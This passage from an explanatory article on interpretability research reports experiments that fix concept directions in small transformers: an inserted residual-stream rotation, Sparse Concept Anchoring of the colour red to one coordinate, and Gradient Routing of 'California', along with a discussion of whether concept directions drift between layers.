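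He then inserted a single fixed rotation between the two halves. It acts on the whole residual stream, including the part that the skip connection carries, and training doesn't change it. The sparse version gives each pair of neighbouring coordinates a quarter turn:

(x, y) → (−y, x)

The dense version does the same along randomly chosen axes, so it mixes all 768 coordinates.

| What Oskin imposed | Usable runs | LAMBADA accuracy | Perplexity |
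|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 of 9 | 0.266 | 19.2 |
| 0 degrees at every layer | 6 of 15 | 0.258 | 19.5 |
| 90 degrees, then 0 degrees | 2 of 8 | 0.161 and 0.237 | 33.0 and 20.6 |
| The same, with the dense rotation | 7 of 8 | 0.257 | 19.3 |
| The same, with the sparse rotation | 9 of 9 | 0.260 | 19.2 |

The choice of rotation hardly mattered. Over 25 runs with 13 different rotations, LAMBADA accuracy averaged 0.263. The apparent gain in reliability over ordinary training is less certain, because all four failures would fall in the same group of nine runs about 8 percent of the time even if the two kinds of run were equally reliable.

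The rotation makes the two-phase target easier to meet, partly because it changes what the angle measures. As in the earlier "spider" example, a quarter turn can align an activation with a token's output direction when the two start at right angles. The first six layers could therefore write the prediction and still leave the activation 90 degrees from the output. Oskin found that a best-fit rotation accounted for only about 38 percent of the change across the boundary, so the later layers probably did write most of the prediction. Applying the rotation to early activations before decoding them would show how much of the prediction they already contained.

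The models also use the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so a token's starting vector normally raises that token's score. A quarter turn makes the starting vector perpendicular to the token's output column. This removes some of the conflict that Lys and colleagues describe, and might help explain why training became more reliable.

The inserted rotation is a matrix on the skip path that changes coordinates between layers, which a standard transformer lacks. Even a component that no layer modifies has a cosine of 0 between its directions before and after the rotation, so comparing directions across the boundary requires applying the rotation to the earlier one first. Within the first half, the concept directions still turned by 28.7 degrees per layer, compared with 29.0 without the inserted rotation, so this experiment did not fix any concept's direction.

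In another experiment, Oskin drew a random set of perpendicular axes and penalised correlations between the activations' coordinates along them in each of the first six layers. Seven of eight runs succeeded, with a LAMBADA accuracy of 0.265 and a perplexity of 19.5. The correlations were 3 to 28 times weaker along these axes than along other sets of axes. However, the penalty does not require a concept to stay on the same axis, so "French" could lie along the fifth axis at one layer and the ninth at the next without increasing it.

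### Placing "red" on one coordinate

Sparse Concept Anchoring assigns a named concept to a direction during training. Fraser and Wielopolski (2025) introduced it for autoencoders in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, using labels on fewer than 0.1 percent of examples for each concept. Fraser describes later work on a transformer in progress reports in Manifund's *Concept control in transformers with sparse concept anchoring*.

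The transformer has four layers and 64 numbers per vector, and keeps every residual vector at length 1. It learns to complete equations such as "red + blue = purple" with 216 colours. Without anchoring, the colours are almost perpendicular to every coordinate axis. Fraser reserved the first coordinate for red by adding two terms to the training loss. If x is an activation's first coordinate, the terms are

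1 − x, for activations in equations with the label "red"

x², for all activations

The anchor term, 1 − x, pulls labelled activations towards the chosen direction, and the repulsion term, x², pushes all activations away from it. Only about 0.12 percent of the training equations had the label. Pure red received it 8 percent of the time, and similar colours sometimes received it too.

The balance between the terms helps explain where related colours end up. Suppose a colour has the label in a fraction p of its equations, and the terms have weights a and r. If we ignore the colour-mixing task, the loss is smallest at x = pa/(2r), capped at 1. When a/(2r) is 10, a colour with the label in 8 percent of its equations ends up at 0.8, one with the label in 2 percent at 0.2, and one that never has it at 0.

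The trained models roughly followed this pattern. Red was closest to the chosen direction, reddish colours such as orange were partly aligned with it, and other colours were nearly perpendicular to it. In an earlier run without the repulsion term, all the other colours had moved with red. Accuracy on the equations stayed within 0.02 of the accuracy of models trained without anchoring. According to the Manifund reports, Fraser looked for the anchoring strength at which accuracy begins to fall, and the main experiments were well below it.

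The labels applied to whole equations, so the anchor term at first pulled every position towards red, including the plus sign. After Fraser gave more weight to the positions already closest to the anchor, the term pulled mostly on the word for red, whichever side of the plus sign it was on.

Fraser applied the anchor at every layer, so the result does not show whether the concept would keep the same direction in a layer without the anchor. The project's code repository, *SCA2* by z0u, lists a sweep over layers as planned work.

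Even in the anchored layers, only part of the representation has to stay fixed. A red activation could have a component of 0.8 along the anchor and another of 0.6 that points in a new direction at each layer. If the other colours averaged to zero, the difference-of-means directions at two layers would have a cosine of 0.64, an angle of about 50 degrees. The model might also mix colours mostly with the changing component and use the anchored one very little. Fraser could test this by removing the anchored component and checking whether the model gets worse only at equations with red, but he has not yet done so in the transformer.

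### Layers left free, and more than one concept

In an earlier experiment, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (*Gradient Routing*, 2024) trained a 20-layer model with 303 million parameters and assigned the word "California" to one coordinate of the residual stream, but only in layers 6 to 18. They changed the gradients, which determine how training adjusts the weights, instead of the loss. Wherever "California" was the next word, they set the gradients for all the other coordinates in those layers to zero, so what the model learned from predicting the word went mainly into the weights that write to the chosen coordinate.

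After training, "California" was the token whose unembedding column aligned best with that coordinate, followed by variants of the word and by "Oregon", "Colorado" and "Texas", which Cloud and colleagues had not routed. The coordinate was therefore still associated with California beyond the constrained layers, at least at the output. Changing the coordinate's value after layer 10 also steered the model towards text about California. But a ranking doesn't show how close the alignment was, and the researchers did not compare the coordinate's effect at different layers.

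Fixing one concept's direction also constrains a model only slightly. Reserving one of 64 coordinates uses the same share of the space as reserving 64 of Llama 3.1 8B's 4,096. Giving thousands of concepts a coordinate each would use up most of the stream. The concepts could share the space if their directions were nearly perpendicular, but repelling other activations from every anchor would then leave little room for anything else. Cloud and colleagues suspect that simple attempts to assign many concepts to separate regions would raise the training loss.

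Red is also an easy case because, like a name or a number, it is available from its own token at the start. Fraser plans to anchor operations such as addition next.

A more direct test of whether concept directions need to drift would train models with a penalty on how far many of these directions turn between neighbouring layers, while leaving the model free to choose the directions. The test would need several forms of the penalty, because the form itself could affect performance. Oskin's two ways of pulling layers towards the output gave perplexities of 22.0 and 19.5 at the same weight. If a single penalty hurt performance, that would therefore not show that drift was useful.
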